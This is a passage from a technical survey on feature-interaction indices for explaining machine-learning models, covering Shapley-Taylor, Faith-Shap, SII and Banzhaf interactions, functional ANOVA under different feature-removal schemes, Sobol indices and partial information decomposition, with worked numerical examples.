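where the sum covers every T that contains S and has more than k members.

**The Banzhaf interaction index** averages Δ_S(T) over all coalitions T with equal weight. Its single-feature version comes from John Banzhaf's work on voting power in the 1960s. A random coalition contains any given feature half the time, so each extra member of T halves the share:

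BZ(S) = Σ m(T)/2^(|T|−|S|), summed over all T ⊇ S

This index satisfies the recursive axiom but not efficiency, even for single features. It does satisfy 2-efficiency, which means that merging two features into one gives a feature whose score is the sum of the two original scores.

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also write these indices as weighted sums of dividends, which makes them easy to compare. For explanations of order 2, the dividend of a set with t ≥ 2 members contributes the following shares.

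| Index | Share for each pair in the set | Share for each single member |
|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/(t−1) | 1/t |
| k-SII | 1/(t−1) | 1/t − 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2/(t(t−1)) | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 6/(t(t+1)) | −2(t−2)/(t(t+1)) |
| Banzhaf | 1/2^(t−2) | 1/2^(t−1) |

For t = 2, every index assigns the whole dividend to the pair, so pair scores can differ between indices only if the model has interactions among three or more features. For t = 3, a pair gets 1/3 of the dividend under Shapley-Taylor and 1/2 under the other four. SII, Faith-Shap and Banzhaf can give different pair scores only if the model has interactions among four or more features.

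When k equals n, there are no dividends of order above k left to divide among smaller sets. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all reduce to the dividends in this case. All three also reduce to the Shapley value when k = 1.

### An interaction among four features

The unanimity game on four features has value 1 when all four are present and 0 otherwise. An order-2 explanation has to describe it with four single-feature scores and six pair scores.

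| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends, up to order 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SII | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| k-SII | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 |

The dividends up to order 2 are all zero, because the whole output belongs to the set of four. Under SII, the single-feature scores sum to 1 and the pair scores to 2, so the total is 3 instead of 1. k-SII removes this excess by subtracting half of each feature's three pair scores from its Shapley value: 1/4 − ½ · 3 · 1/3 = −1/4. The total is then 4 · (−1/4) + 6 · 1/3 = 1. The Shapley-Taylor scores also sum to 1 (6 · 1/6), as do the Faith-Shap scores (−4/5 from single features and 9/5 from pairs).

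The pair scores differ because each index favours coalitions of different sizes. Suppose that we keep each of the other two features with probability p. The pair's discrete derivative is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, so on average it is p². Tsai and colleagues collect formulas that express the indices as averages over p, and in this game they work out as follows:

- The dividend uses p = 0, which gives 0.
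- Banzhaf uses p = ½, which gives 1/4.
- SII weights all values of p equally, which gives 1/3.
- Shapley-Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − p), which favours small coalitions and gives 1/6.
- Faith-Shap uses the weight 6p(1 − p), which favours middling ones and gives 3/10.

The negative single scores make sense only as terms in a sum, since adding a feature never lowers the value of this game. The next table shows the value each set of scores predicts for coalitions of each size. The last column is the squared error, weighted as in Faith-Shap.

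| Scores | One feature | Two | Three | Four | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Shapley value (k = 1) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3.25 |
| k-SII | −1/4 | −1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.08 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | −1/10 | 3/10 | 1 | 0.55 |

A coalition of three features contains three pairs, so Faith-Shap's pair scores alone would predict 9/10, while the true value is 0. The three negative single-feature scores lower the prediction to 3/10. As a coalition grows from two features to four, the number of pairs rises from one to three to six, so the positive pair scores nearly cancel the negative single-feature scores in small coalitions but outweigh them in the full one. In effect, the index fits a quadratic function of coalition size to a sudden jump in value.

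A word with a single score of −1/5 can still contribute positively to the prediction once its pair scores are included. If we split each pair score equally between its two members and add the single score, Faith-Shap gives −1/5 + ½ · 3 · 3/10 = 1/4, which is the Shapley value. k-SII and Shapley-Taylor also give 1/4. All three indices recover the Shapley value in every game, because the recombined scores satisfy the four axioms and only the Shapley value does that. An analyst therefore cannot use Shapley values to choose among these three efficient indices.

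### The arguments over Shapley-Taylor

Dhamdhere and colleagues developed the Shapley-Taylor index because they found SII's results hard to interpret. In one of their examples, the model is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each x is 1 or 0. They expected a score of 1 for each feature and an equal share of c (c/3) for each pair, which Shapley-Taylor gives. Under SII each pair scores c/2, for a total of 3c/2. Correcting the single scores, as k-SII does, makes them 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is greater than 6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but its own formula gives 1 − c/6.) The excess grows with the number of interacting features. When all n features must be present, the SII pair scores add up to n/2 times the interaction's coefficient.

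Their other example is a majority vote, where every pair scores zero under SII because SII gives each coalition size the same total weight. When the value depends only on size, the discrete derivative of a pair is the difference between one step in value and the next. Adding these differences leaves only the last step minus the first. With three or more voters, neither the first nor the last to join changes the result, so the score is zero. Shapley-Taylor instead divides the total of 1 equally among the pairs.

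Tsai and colleagues in turn criticized Shapley-Taylor because its scores below the top order reflect only what happens when features join an empty coalition. With k = 2, a feature's own score is v({i}) − v(∅), regardless of what the feature contributes to larger coalitions. The pair scores therefore include all other effects.

To illustrate this, they imagined eleven people working on a task. One person alone produces nothing. A larger group produces one unit per person, minus p for every pair in it, because any two people may fail to cooperate. Sensible scores would be close to 1 for each person and −p for each pair. The k-SII row below follows from the SII scores they report.

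| Index | Person, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | Person, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| SII | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| k-SII | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.009 | −0.213 |

With p = 0.1, Shapley-Taylor gives pairs a positive score although every pair reduces the output. For six people, who produce 4.5 units, the Faith-Shap scores predict about 4.3, the k-SII scores predict 3 and the Shapley-Taylor scores predict 1.5. With p = 0.2, all eleven people produce nothing and every Shapley-Taylor score is zero, even though any group of two to ten produces something.

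In the second example, a family already owns one wind turbine and builds more at a falling cost per turbine, so pairs should have positive scores. Faith-Shap (0.07) and Banzhaf (0.09) give positive scores, but SII (−0.12) and Shapley-Taylor (−0.29) give negative ones.

These examples are somewhat unfair to Shapley-Taylor. One-member coalitions determine its single scores, and in both examples those coalitions are exceptions to the general pattern. A worker's score of zero is also correct if the question is only what that worker produces alone.

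Shapley-Taylor is also more stable as k rises. Once k exceeds a set's size, the set's score equals its dividend and no longer changes, whereas under Faith-Shap every score can change. In the four-feature game, a single feature's Faith-Shap score goes from 1/4 to −1/5 to 1/20 to 0 as k rises from 1 to 4, while its Shapley-Taylor score drops from 1/4 to 0 at k = 2 and stays there. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that their top-order scores mix interactions of different sizes, and that a larger k reduces the problem but makes the explanation longer. Shapley-Taylor therefore suits an analyst who wants lower-order scores without this mixing and can treat the top order as a remainder. Faith-Shap is the better choice for predicting the model's output on partial inputs.

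SII also has a claim to be optimal, by a different criterion from Faith-Shap's. *KernelSHAP-IQ*, by Fumagalli and colleagues, gives a least-squares form of SII for pairs. A year earlier, *SHAP-IQ*, by several of the same researchers, had considered it unlikely that anyone would find a least-squares form for SII. The new method first fits the Shapley values, then fits pair scores to the remaining errors, with weights that differ from those of Faith-Shap. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the best pair scores are those of SII. For higher orders, they have a conjecture that held in numerical checks. Faith-Shap fits all orders at once, while SII adds one order at a time and leaves its earlier scores unchanged.

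### Comparisons on trained models

For *shapiq*, Muschalik and colleagues measured how well k-SII, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and a least-squares version of Banzhaf predict the values of all coalitions, at every order from 1 to n. They used synthetic games with a single interaction and games from trained models. In the games from trained models, explanations that included pairwise interactions fitted much better than Shapley values alone. The fit of Faith-Shap improved with every further order, while that of k-SII and Shapley-Taylor did not always. In the synthetic games, low-order explanations of all kinds fitted worse as the interaction grew larger.

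Muschalik and colleagues used an R² with nearly the same weights as the error that Faith-Shap minimises, so Faith-Shap was bound to do well. It is more informative that k-SII with pairs was also consistently much better than Shapley values. They recommend k-SII as a default, and suggest choosing another index where the application calls for it.

Tsai and colleagues compared how many model calls each index needs to bring the average squared error of its estimated pair scores below 0.001. They tested a version of BERT that classified film reviews, with 15 words per input, and a set of boosted decision trees trained on bank marketing data with 17 features. To measure the error, they computed the exact pair scores from all coalitions, 32,768 for each review and 131,072 for each bank customer.

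| Index | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| SII | 3,960 | 10,422 |

These are averages over 50 inputs and 20 random seeds. The researchers estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the other two indices by sampling random orders of the features, so we cannot conclude that Faith-Shap inherently needs fewer calls. Later estimators, including SHAP-IQ and the ProxySHAP method of Thies and colleagues, need far fewer calls for SII than sampling random orders does.

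Most of the word pairs these methods find are easy to understand. In the review "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative Faith-Shap score, but the pair scored +0.818. In a negative review, "only" and "good" each had a positive score, but the pair scored −0.375. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied Shapley-Taylor to an older sentiment network and also found negation. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", one pair of words accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the model's score.

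Dhamdhere and colleagues also studied a random forest that predicted Boston house prices. Most of its influential pairs were substitutes, so when both features lowered the predicted price, their pair score was positive. They suspected that correlation between the features caused this. They had removed each feature by replacing it with its average, which ignores any such correlation.

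## Functional ANOVA and the treatment of missing features

Correlated features make every interaction score harder to interpret, because each feature that the analyst keeps also carries information about the ones removed. Statisticians have long studied this problem in connection with functional ANOVA, a way of writing the whole model as a sum of functions, one for each subset of its inputs:

F(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), summed over all S ⊆ N

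The term f_∅ is a constant, the terms for single features are main effects, and the terms for larger sets are interaction effects. Many different sums equal F, since one could put the whole model into the last term and leave the others at zero. The usual way to choose among them is a recursion. It starts from the restricted prediction F_S(x), the model's output with only S kept, and subtracts the terms of all smaller sets:

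f_S(x) = F_S(x) − Σ f_T(x), summed over all T ⊂ S other than S itself

This is the recursion for dividends, with F_S(x) as the value of the coalition. Fumagalli and colleagues prove by induction on the size of S that, at any input x, f_S(x) is exactly the dividend m(S) of the local game. They differ only in that a dividend is a number and an ANOVA term is a function. In the model of California house prices, the ANOVA term for latitude and longitude has a value at every location in the state, and the dividend for a particular property is the value at its location.

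With baseline removal and a smooth model F, f_S is the sum of all the terms in F's Taylor series around the baseline that involve every feature in S and no others.

### One model under three kinds of removal

The terms are dividends, so they depend on how the analyst removes features. Fumagalli and colleagues work out this dependence for the model F = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ with normally distributed inputs. To keep the formulas short, we assume that both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and the baseline is 0.

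| Term | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_∅ | 0 | β₁₂ρ | β₁₂ρ |
| f₁ | β₁x₁ | β₁x₁ − β₁₂ρ | (β₁ + ρβ₂)x₁ + β₁₂ρ(x₁² − 1) |
| f₁₂ | β₁₂x₁x₂ | β₁₂(x₁x₂ + ρ) | β₁₂(x₁x₂ + ρ) − ρ(β₂x₁ + β₁x₂) − β₁₂ρ(x₁² + x₂²) |

(For f₂, swap the indices in f₁.)

Baseline removal reproduces the model's own formula here only because the baseline is 0. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that a model of this kind can be rewritten without main effects. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, and a baseline of −1 for both features gives that decomposition.

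Marginal removal lowers each main effect by β₁₂ρ and raises the interaction by the same amount. When both features are missing, marginal removal draws them from their joint distribution, so the product x₁x₂ averages ρ. When only one is missing, marginal removal draws it independently of the fixed feature, with mean 0, so the product averages 0.

Conditional removal changes much more, because each kept feature also predicts the missing one. The numbers below are for β₁ = β₂ = β₁₂ = 1 and a correlation of 0.5, at the input (1, 1), where the prediction is 3.

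| Removal | f_∅ | f₁ | f₂ | f₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The interaction is 1, 1.5 or −0.5 for the same model at the same input.

Without the product term, the model is x₁ + x₂. With baseline or marginal removal, each feature has an effect of 1 at this input and there is no interaction. With conditional removal, learning that x₁ = 1 also raises the expected value of x₂ from 0 to 0.5, so f₁ is 1.5, and by symmetry f₂ is too. These add up to 3, but the prediction is 2, so the interaction is −1. For the general additive model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, the interaction is −ρ(β₂x₁ + β₁x₂). Conditional removal thus gives an additive model an interaction term, which corrects for counting the shared information twice.

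If the features are independent, marginal and conditional removal give the same terms. A baseline at the mean also gives these terms if the model is linear in each feature separately, but it may not otherwise. For example, suppose the model is x², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The effect of x at x = 1 is then 1 with a baseline of 0, but 0 with marginal removal, because the average of x² is 1.

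### Variance shares and Sobol indices

With independent inputs, each ANOVA term averages to zero over any one of its own features. Take two different sets S and T. At least one feature belongs to only one of them, and averaging the product f_S·f_T over that feature first gives zero. The terms are therefore orthogonal, and their variances add up to the variance of the model:

Var[F(X)] = Σ σ_S², where σ_S² = Var[f_S(X)]

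Sobol indices, which Ilya Sobol developed for sensitivity analysis, add up these variances over different groups of terms. The closed index of S covers all terms whose feature sets are subsets of S. The total index covers all terms whose sets share at least one feature with S. Hooker's superset measure adds up the variances of all terms whose sets contain S.

For example, let F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with independent standard normal inputs. Each of the five terms has variance 1, so the total is 5. The closed index of x₁ is 1 and its total index is 3, or 20% and 60% of the variance. For the pair x₁, x₂, the closed index is 3, the total index is 4 and the superset measure is 2. The total indices of the three features add up to 8 instead of 5, because they count each interaction once for every feature in it. Art Owen proposed using Shapley values instead, which are 1.83, 1.83 and 1.33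 in this example.

The sensitivity game's value function is the closed index, so its dividends are the variances σ_S², but only when the inputs are independent. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that when the inputs are dependent, under conditional removal, the dividend of S also includes the covariances between all pairs of different terms whose sets have union S.

The additive model x₁ + x₂ shows how large this effect can be. With a correlation of 0.5, its variance is 3. Under conditional removal, either feature alone has value 1.5² = 2.25, so the pair's dividend is 3 − 2.25 − 2.25 = −1.5. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the coalitional decomposition of parameters of interest*, show that this split of the variance is exact under any dependence, and that independence guarantees that no term is negative. Without that guarantee, we cannot read the terms as shares of the variance.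 In this example, each feature would explain 75% of the variance and their interaction −50%.

Marginal removal gives the pair's dividend the opposite sign. Each feature alone has value 1 and both together have value 3, so the dividend is +1. In this model, a positive correlation looks like redundancy under conditional removal and synergy under marginal removal.

This matters for the California sensitivity game, where latitude and longitude had a negative dividend under marginal removal. The state runs from north-west to south-east, so the two coordinates are strongly negatively correlated. If the predicted price falls as either one increases, their effects partly cancel across the state, which would make the dividend negative even without redundancy.

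### Decompositions for dependent inputs

Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 dealt with dependence by replacing the recursion with a constrained least-squares problem. In this generalized ANOVA the terms still add up to F, but each one must satisfy a condition called hierarchical orthogonality:

E[f_S(X_S)·g(X_T)] = 0 for every T ⊂ S other than S itself, and every function g

An interaction term may therefore contain only what no function of fewer of its features can explain. For x₁ + x₂ the solution is f₁ = x₁, f₂ = x₂ and f₁₂ = 0, whatever the correlation, so an additive model stays additive. For the earlier model with a product, the interaction becomes

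f₁₂ = β₁₂·[x₁x₂ − ρ − (ρ/(1 + ρ²))·(x₁² + x₂² − 2)]

which is the part of the product that a curve in x₁ plus a curve in x₂ cannot fit. At the input (1, 1) with a correlation of 0.5, the constant is 0.5, each main effect is 1 and the interaction is 0.5.

The condition applies only between a set and its subsets, so the main effects x₁ and x₂ still correlate with each other, and the total variance includes their covariance as well as the variances of the individual terms. Möbius inversion of conditional expectations also no longer gives the terms, so the analyst has to solve for them jointly.

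For models built from decision trees, Lengerich and colleagues found a simple way to do this. They were interested in additive models with pairwise interactions, which analysts use because they can plot and inspect each term. In such a model, one can move part of a main effect into an interaction without changing any prediction, so two plots of the same model may contradict each other. Their procedure, purification, moves as much as possible into the smaller terms:

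1. Take the table of an interaction and compute the average of each row, weighted by how common each cell is in the data.
2. Subtract that average from the row and add it to the main effect of the row's feature.
3. Do the same for the columns, and repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Move the averages of the main effects into the constant.

For larger interactions, the procedure starts at the highest order and works down. With uniform weights, one pass through the rows and columns is enough. With other weights, Lengerich and colleagues prove that the number of passes grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. On several real datasets, purification changed the plots considerably and sometimes reversed their interpretation.

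When all four combinations of two bits are equally common, purification splits their AND into a constant of ¼, main effects of ±¼, and an interaction of ¼ where the bits agree and −¼ where they differ. The OR has the same main effects, but its interaction has the opposite sign. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that AND and OR are both XOR, which detects whether two bits differ, with main effects added.

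If the bits agree 80% of the time, the interaction of the AND is 0.1 where they agree and −0.4 where they differ. The rare combinations now have the larger values. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, give the general formula for binary inputs:

f_S(x) = c_S·χ_S(x)/(2^|S|·p_S(x_S))

Here χ_S(x) is 1 if an even number of the features in S equal 1 and −1 otherwise, and p_S is the probability of the values x_S. When we average f_S over one of its own features, the weights p_S cancel the denominator, leaving two terms of equal size and opposite sign that sum to zero. We find the coefficients c_S by solving a linear system with 2ⁿ unknowns.

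The same group has since extended this approach to other kinds of input. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives a closed form for categorical features under any dependence. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) treats continuous features by dividing products of polynomials by the density of the data. The density must never come close to zero within a rectangular region, which excludes data with impossible combinations, such as Californian latitudes with Nevadan longitudes. In the group's experiments, main effects and pairs often captured most of the variance of the model's output.

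### The Fourier transform as an ANOVA of the game

We can also apply ANOVA to a game instead of a model. Flip a fair coin for each feature to decide whether to keep it, and treat v(S) as a function of the n results. The coins are independent even when the features are not, so the variance always splits cleanly. Each coin has only two outcomes, so each ANOVA term is one number times a parity function:

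v(S) = Σ a(T)·(−1)^|S∩T|, summed over all T ⊆ N

a(T) = 2^(−n) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S), summed over all S ⊆ N

This is the Fourier (or Walsh) transform of the game. The squares of all the coefficients except a(∅) add up to the variance of v over random coalitions. Keeping only the largest coefficients therefore gives the best possible R² on randomly masked inputs for that number of Fourier terms.

To convert these coefficients into dividends, let xᵢ again be 1 for a kept feature and 0 for a removed one. Then (−1)^xᵢ = 1 − 2xᵢ, and multiplying out the parity function of a set S gives an AND for each of its subsets. Collecting the terms leads to a formula that Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) list in *ProxySPEX*:

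m(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ a(S), summed over all S ⊇ T

Solving for xᵢ instead gives the conversion in the other direction:

a(T) = (−1)^|T| Σ m(S)/2^|S|, summed over all S ⊇ T

In the unanimity game on four features, the single dividend of 1 becomes 16 Fourier coefficients, each 1/16 or −1/16. Multiplying a(T) by (−2)^|T| gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which is 1/8 for each feature and 1/4 for each pair in that game. If the coins are biased and keep each feature with probability p, the same construction gives discrete derivatives averaged over the random subsets those coins produce, and these averages approach the dividends as p goes to 0.

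Fourier coefficients also average out the noise that dividends amplify. With ten features and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each output, the noise in a Fourier coefficient has standard deviation σ/32, compared with 32σ for the tenth-order dividend.

### Comparing removal choices in experiments

Fumagalli and colleagues compared the three kinds of removal on synthetic data for which they knew the exact conditional distributions. They drew 10,000 samples of four normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 between every pair, and fitted linear models that contained the correct terms. The fourth feature had no influence on the target. They then explained the prediction at (1, 1, 1, 1) by measuring what each feature adds to the empty coalition, its Shapley value, and what the prediction loses when only that feature is missing.

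The simplest target was 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃. For a correlation of 0.9, the formula for conditional means of normal variables gives the exact values.

| Removal and measure | x₁, x₂ and x₃, each | x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline or marginal, all three measures | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional, added to the empty coalition | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Conditional, Shapley value | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Conditional, removed from the full coalition | 0.07 | 0 |

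The fitted models followed this pattern. With conditional removal, a feature the model does not use scores almost as high as the other three when it is added first, because it predicts them. Removing any one feature from the full coalition changes almost nothing, because the remaining three predict it.

Correlation also affects marginal removal in a second target, 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, so does the average of x₁x₂, which raises the effect of adding x₃ to the empty coalition from 2 to 2.9. With baseline removal, the effect stays at 2.

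The real-data results use only marginal or baseline removal, so they don't compare all three methods, but they do show what can go wrong when removal creates unrealistic inputs. In the risk game for a neural network trained on California house prices, which had an R² of about 0.75, latitude alone and longitude alone both had negative importance. The network predicted worse with one real coordinate and one random one than with both drawn at random. The interaction between the two was strongly positive. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute the negative values to marginal removal and advise interpreting such scores with caution.

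Other interactions were easier to interpret. In the sensitivity game for a boosted-tree model of the same prices, median income had almost no effect on its own but a strong effect when all other features were present, largely through its interactions with location. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day interacted positively with whether it was a working day, as one would expect from commuting.

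Baseline removal caused a different problem in a small language model that scored film reviews from −1 to 1. The sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" scored 0.81, but a sentence made up only of mask tokens scored 0.54. The explanation therefore accounted for only the 0.27 rise from an already positive baseline. The word "but" had a negative effect on its own, yet its positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable" made its Shapley value positive.

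### Explaining the model or the data

Researchers have long disputed whether to use marginal or conditional removal. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to explain the model or the data. They found that different choices worked better for credit risk and biological discovery. Someone who wants to know why a model refused a loan is asking about the model, while a biologist looking for genes related to a disease is asking about the data. Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability*, write that this distinction has caused endless confusion and many unnecessary debates.

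The advantage of marginal removal is that a feature the model ignores always scores zero and an additive model has no interactions in the local game. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* gives the example of body-mass index and weight, which are strongly correlated. Marginal removal can show which of the two a model uses, which helps with debugging. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) argues that analysts should avoid conditional removal altogether, because it infers causation from correlation.

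The argument for conditional removal is that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs, such as the neural network's errors on random coordinates, may be irrelevant to how it works in practice. Conditional removal also spreads credit among correlated features, which can reveal hidden dependencies. If a lender's model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, marginal removal gives ethnicity a score of zero, whereas conditional removal can show that the predictions vary with ethnicity. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly objects that baseline and marginal removal give too much weight to a model's algebra and too little to the statistics of the data.

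The conditional distributions are hard to estimate. *Explaining by Removing* suggests that training a separate model for each subset of features should give the best approximation, but this quickly becomes impossible as the number of features grows.

Generalized ANOVA avoids some of this conflict. It depends only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur in the data, but it still gives no terms to features the model ignores and no interactions to additive models. This works only if the features are not too closely related. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, for example, the models F = x₁ and F = x₂ give the same output on every input that can occur, so no method that uses only those inputs can distinguish them. Marginal removal can, but only by evaluating the models on inputs that never occur.

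## Partial information decomposition and its conflicting axioms

Two features that always take the same value carry the same information. The subset lattice has one position for each feature and one for the pair, but none for the information they share. This redundancy has to appear as a negative number at the pair, where it can cancel against synergy, the information that the features carry only jointly. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, gives redundancy and synergy separate positions. It divides up the mutual information between several sources, such as a model's features, and a target Y, such as the true label or the model's output.

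### Four atoms and three equations

Let I₁ and I₂ be the information that X₁ and X₂ each carry about Y, and let I₁₂ be the information they carry together. PID divides these amounts among four atoms: the redundancy Red, which either source can supply; the unique information Un₁ and Un₂, which only X₁ and only X₂ can supply, respectively; and the synergy Syn, which requires both sources.

I₁ = Red + Un₁

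I₂ = Red + Un₂

I₁₂ = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

The joint distribution determines the left-hand sides, but three equations cannot determine four unknowns. If we add δ to Red and Syn and subtract it from Un₁ and Un₂, all three sums stay the same. Any one atom fixes the other three, so a two-source PID needs one more number. Most researchers supply it by defining redundancy.

The difference between synergy and redundancy does not depend on that definition. In the game v(S) = I(X_S;Y), the empty coalition has value 0, and the pair's dividend is

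m({1,2}) = I₁₂ − I₁ − I₂ = Syn − Red

Redundant information counts towards both I₁ and I₂, so the two features' own dividends include it twice, and the pair's dividend subtracts one copy. Information theorists call the negative of the pair's dividend, I₁ + I₂ − I₁₂, the co-information. The pair's dividend was 1 bit for the parity of two coin flips, and it is −1 bit if both sources are copies of a fair coin Y.

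An AND gate is less clear-cut. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 only if both are 1. Y then equals 1 a quarter of the time and has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Y is always 0 when X₁ = 0 and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when X₁ = 1, so knowing X₁ leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits and I₁ = 0.311 bits. By symmetry, I₂ is the same. Both inputs together determine Y, so I₁₂ = 0.811 bits. Synergy therefore exceeds redundancy by 0.811 − 0.622 = 0.189 bits.

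It is unclear how much redundancy there is. The independence of the inputs suggests that they share nothing, but a 0 at either one makes the output 0, so they may have some information in common.

### The segment of nonnegative decompositions

One way to narrow the choice is to rule out negative atoms. Redundancy then cannot exceed I₁ or I₂, since a unique atom would become negative, and it cannot be less than the co-information, since the synergy would. It must lie between

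max(0, I₁ + I₂ − I₁₂) and min(I₁, I₂)

Goodwell and Kumar had already noted these limits. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, a paper from November 2026, use them to place all nonnegative two-source decompositions of a distribution on a single line segment. Moving along the segment takes an equal amount out of each unique atom and adds that amount to both redundancy and synergy. They call this amount the overlap. For the AND gate, these are the two ends and one point in between, which belongs to a measure called I_dep:

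| Position | Redundancy | Unique, each | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| I_dep | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 |
| Upper end | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 |

The segment shrinks to a point if one source carries no information about the target, or none beyond what the other source does. All nonnegative measures then agree, as they do for parity and for two exact copies. In all other cases, the answer depends on how the measure defines "the same information".

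### What counts as the same information

Van Santen and colleagues show that several well-known redundancy measures have the same form. Each is the largest co-information among a set of joint distributions that share certain properties with the real one, or zero if that maximum is negative. The fewer properties the distributions must share with the real one, the larger the set and the higher the measured redundancy.

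At the lower end of the segment, the set contains only the real distribution. Hi-Fi, a feature-importance method, belongs here. It compares how strongly a feature and the target depend on each other given different sets of other features. With two sources, it yields redundancy or synergy but never both.

James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield proposed I_dep, which builds a model of the data by adding pairwise relations one at a time. The unique information of X₁ is the smallest gain in information from adding the relation between X₁ and Y. In terms of the recipe, the set contains all distributions with the same three pairwise relations, plus one in which the target is the only link between the sources. That last distribution produces the figure for the AND gate. If Y = 1, both inputs are 1. If Y = 0, each input is 1 with probability ⅓, and we now draw the two independently. Overall, the inputs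 agree two thirds of the time, so their mutual information is 1 − 0.918 = 0.082 bits.

BROJA is named after the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay. It considers all joint distributions that preserve each source's relation to the target, and lets the relation between the sources vary. In the AND gate, both inputs have the same relation to Y, so one of these distributions makes X₂ an exact copy of X₁. In that distribution, all 0.311 bits that each input carries about Y are redundant. More generally, BROJA gives X₁ no unique information if adding noise to X₂ could reproduce X₁'s relation to the target.

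Minimum mutual information (MMI) uses only I₁ and I₂, and takes the smaller as the redundancy. This amounts to assuming that the stronger source carries all the information about the target that the weaker one does.

The original measure of Williams and Beer, I_min, works outcome by outcome. The specific information of a source about an outcome y is

I(X;y) = Σ p(x|y) log [p(y|x)/p(y)], summed over all x

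and I_min takes the smaller of the two sources' values for each y, then averages over y. It can be lower than MMI when the two sources are informative about different outcomes. It is never lower than BROJA.

Suppose two sensors each report a fair bit Y with an independent 10% chance of error. Each provides 0.531 bits of information about Y, and together they provide 0.742. Under BROJA, 0.531 bits are redundant and none are unique, since either sensor could replace the other, and the 0.211 bits gained from having both are synergy. Hi-Fi and I_dep give 0.320 bits of redundancy, 0.211 bits unique to each sensor, and no synergy. BROJA depends only on how accurate each sensor is, whereas the other two also reflect differences between the sensors' errors.

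Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, use only the distribution in which the sources are linked only through the target. This gives a closed formula that needs no optimisation, and they prove that it satisfies a long list of proposed axioms for two sources. On the AND gate it agrees with I_dep. But Van Santen and colleagues point out that its result can fall outside the segment. If X₁ and X₂ are the same noisy copy of Y, again with 10% errors, the formula gives only 0.320 bits of redundancy. This leaves 0.211 bits of unique information for each source, even though the two are identical, and −0.211 bits of synergy.

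### Signed pointwise measures

Other measures start from single observations. The pointwise information log [p(y|x)/p(y)] is negative when x makes the actual outcome y less likely. Its average over all observations is the mutual information, which is never negative, but the atoms built from pointwise information can be negative.

Robin Ince's I_ccs counts information as shared only where both sources change the surprisal of the outcome in the same direction. Finn and Lizier write pointwise information as the surprisal of x minus the surprisal of x given y. Their measure I±, also called R_min, is the minimum of the first term across the sources minus the minimum of the second.

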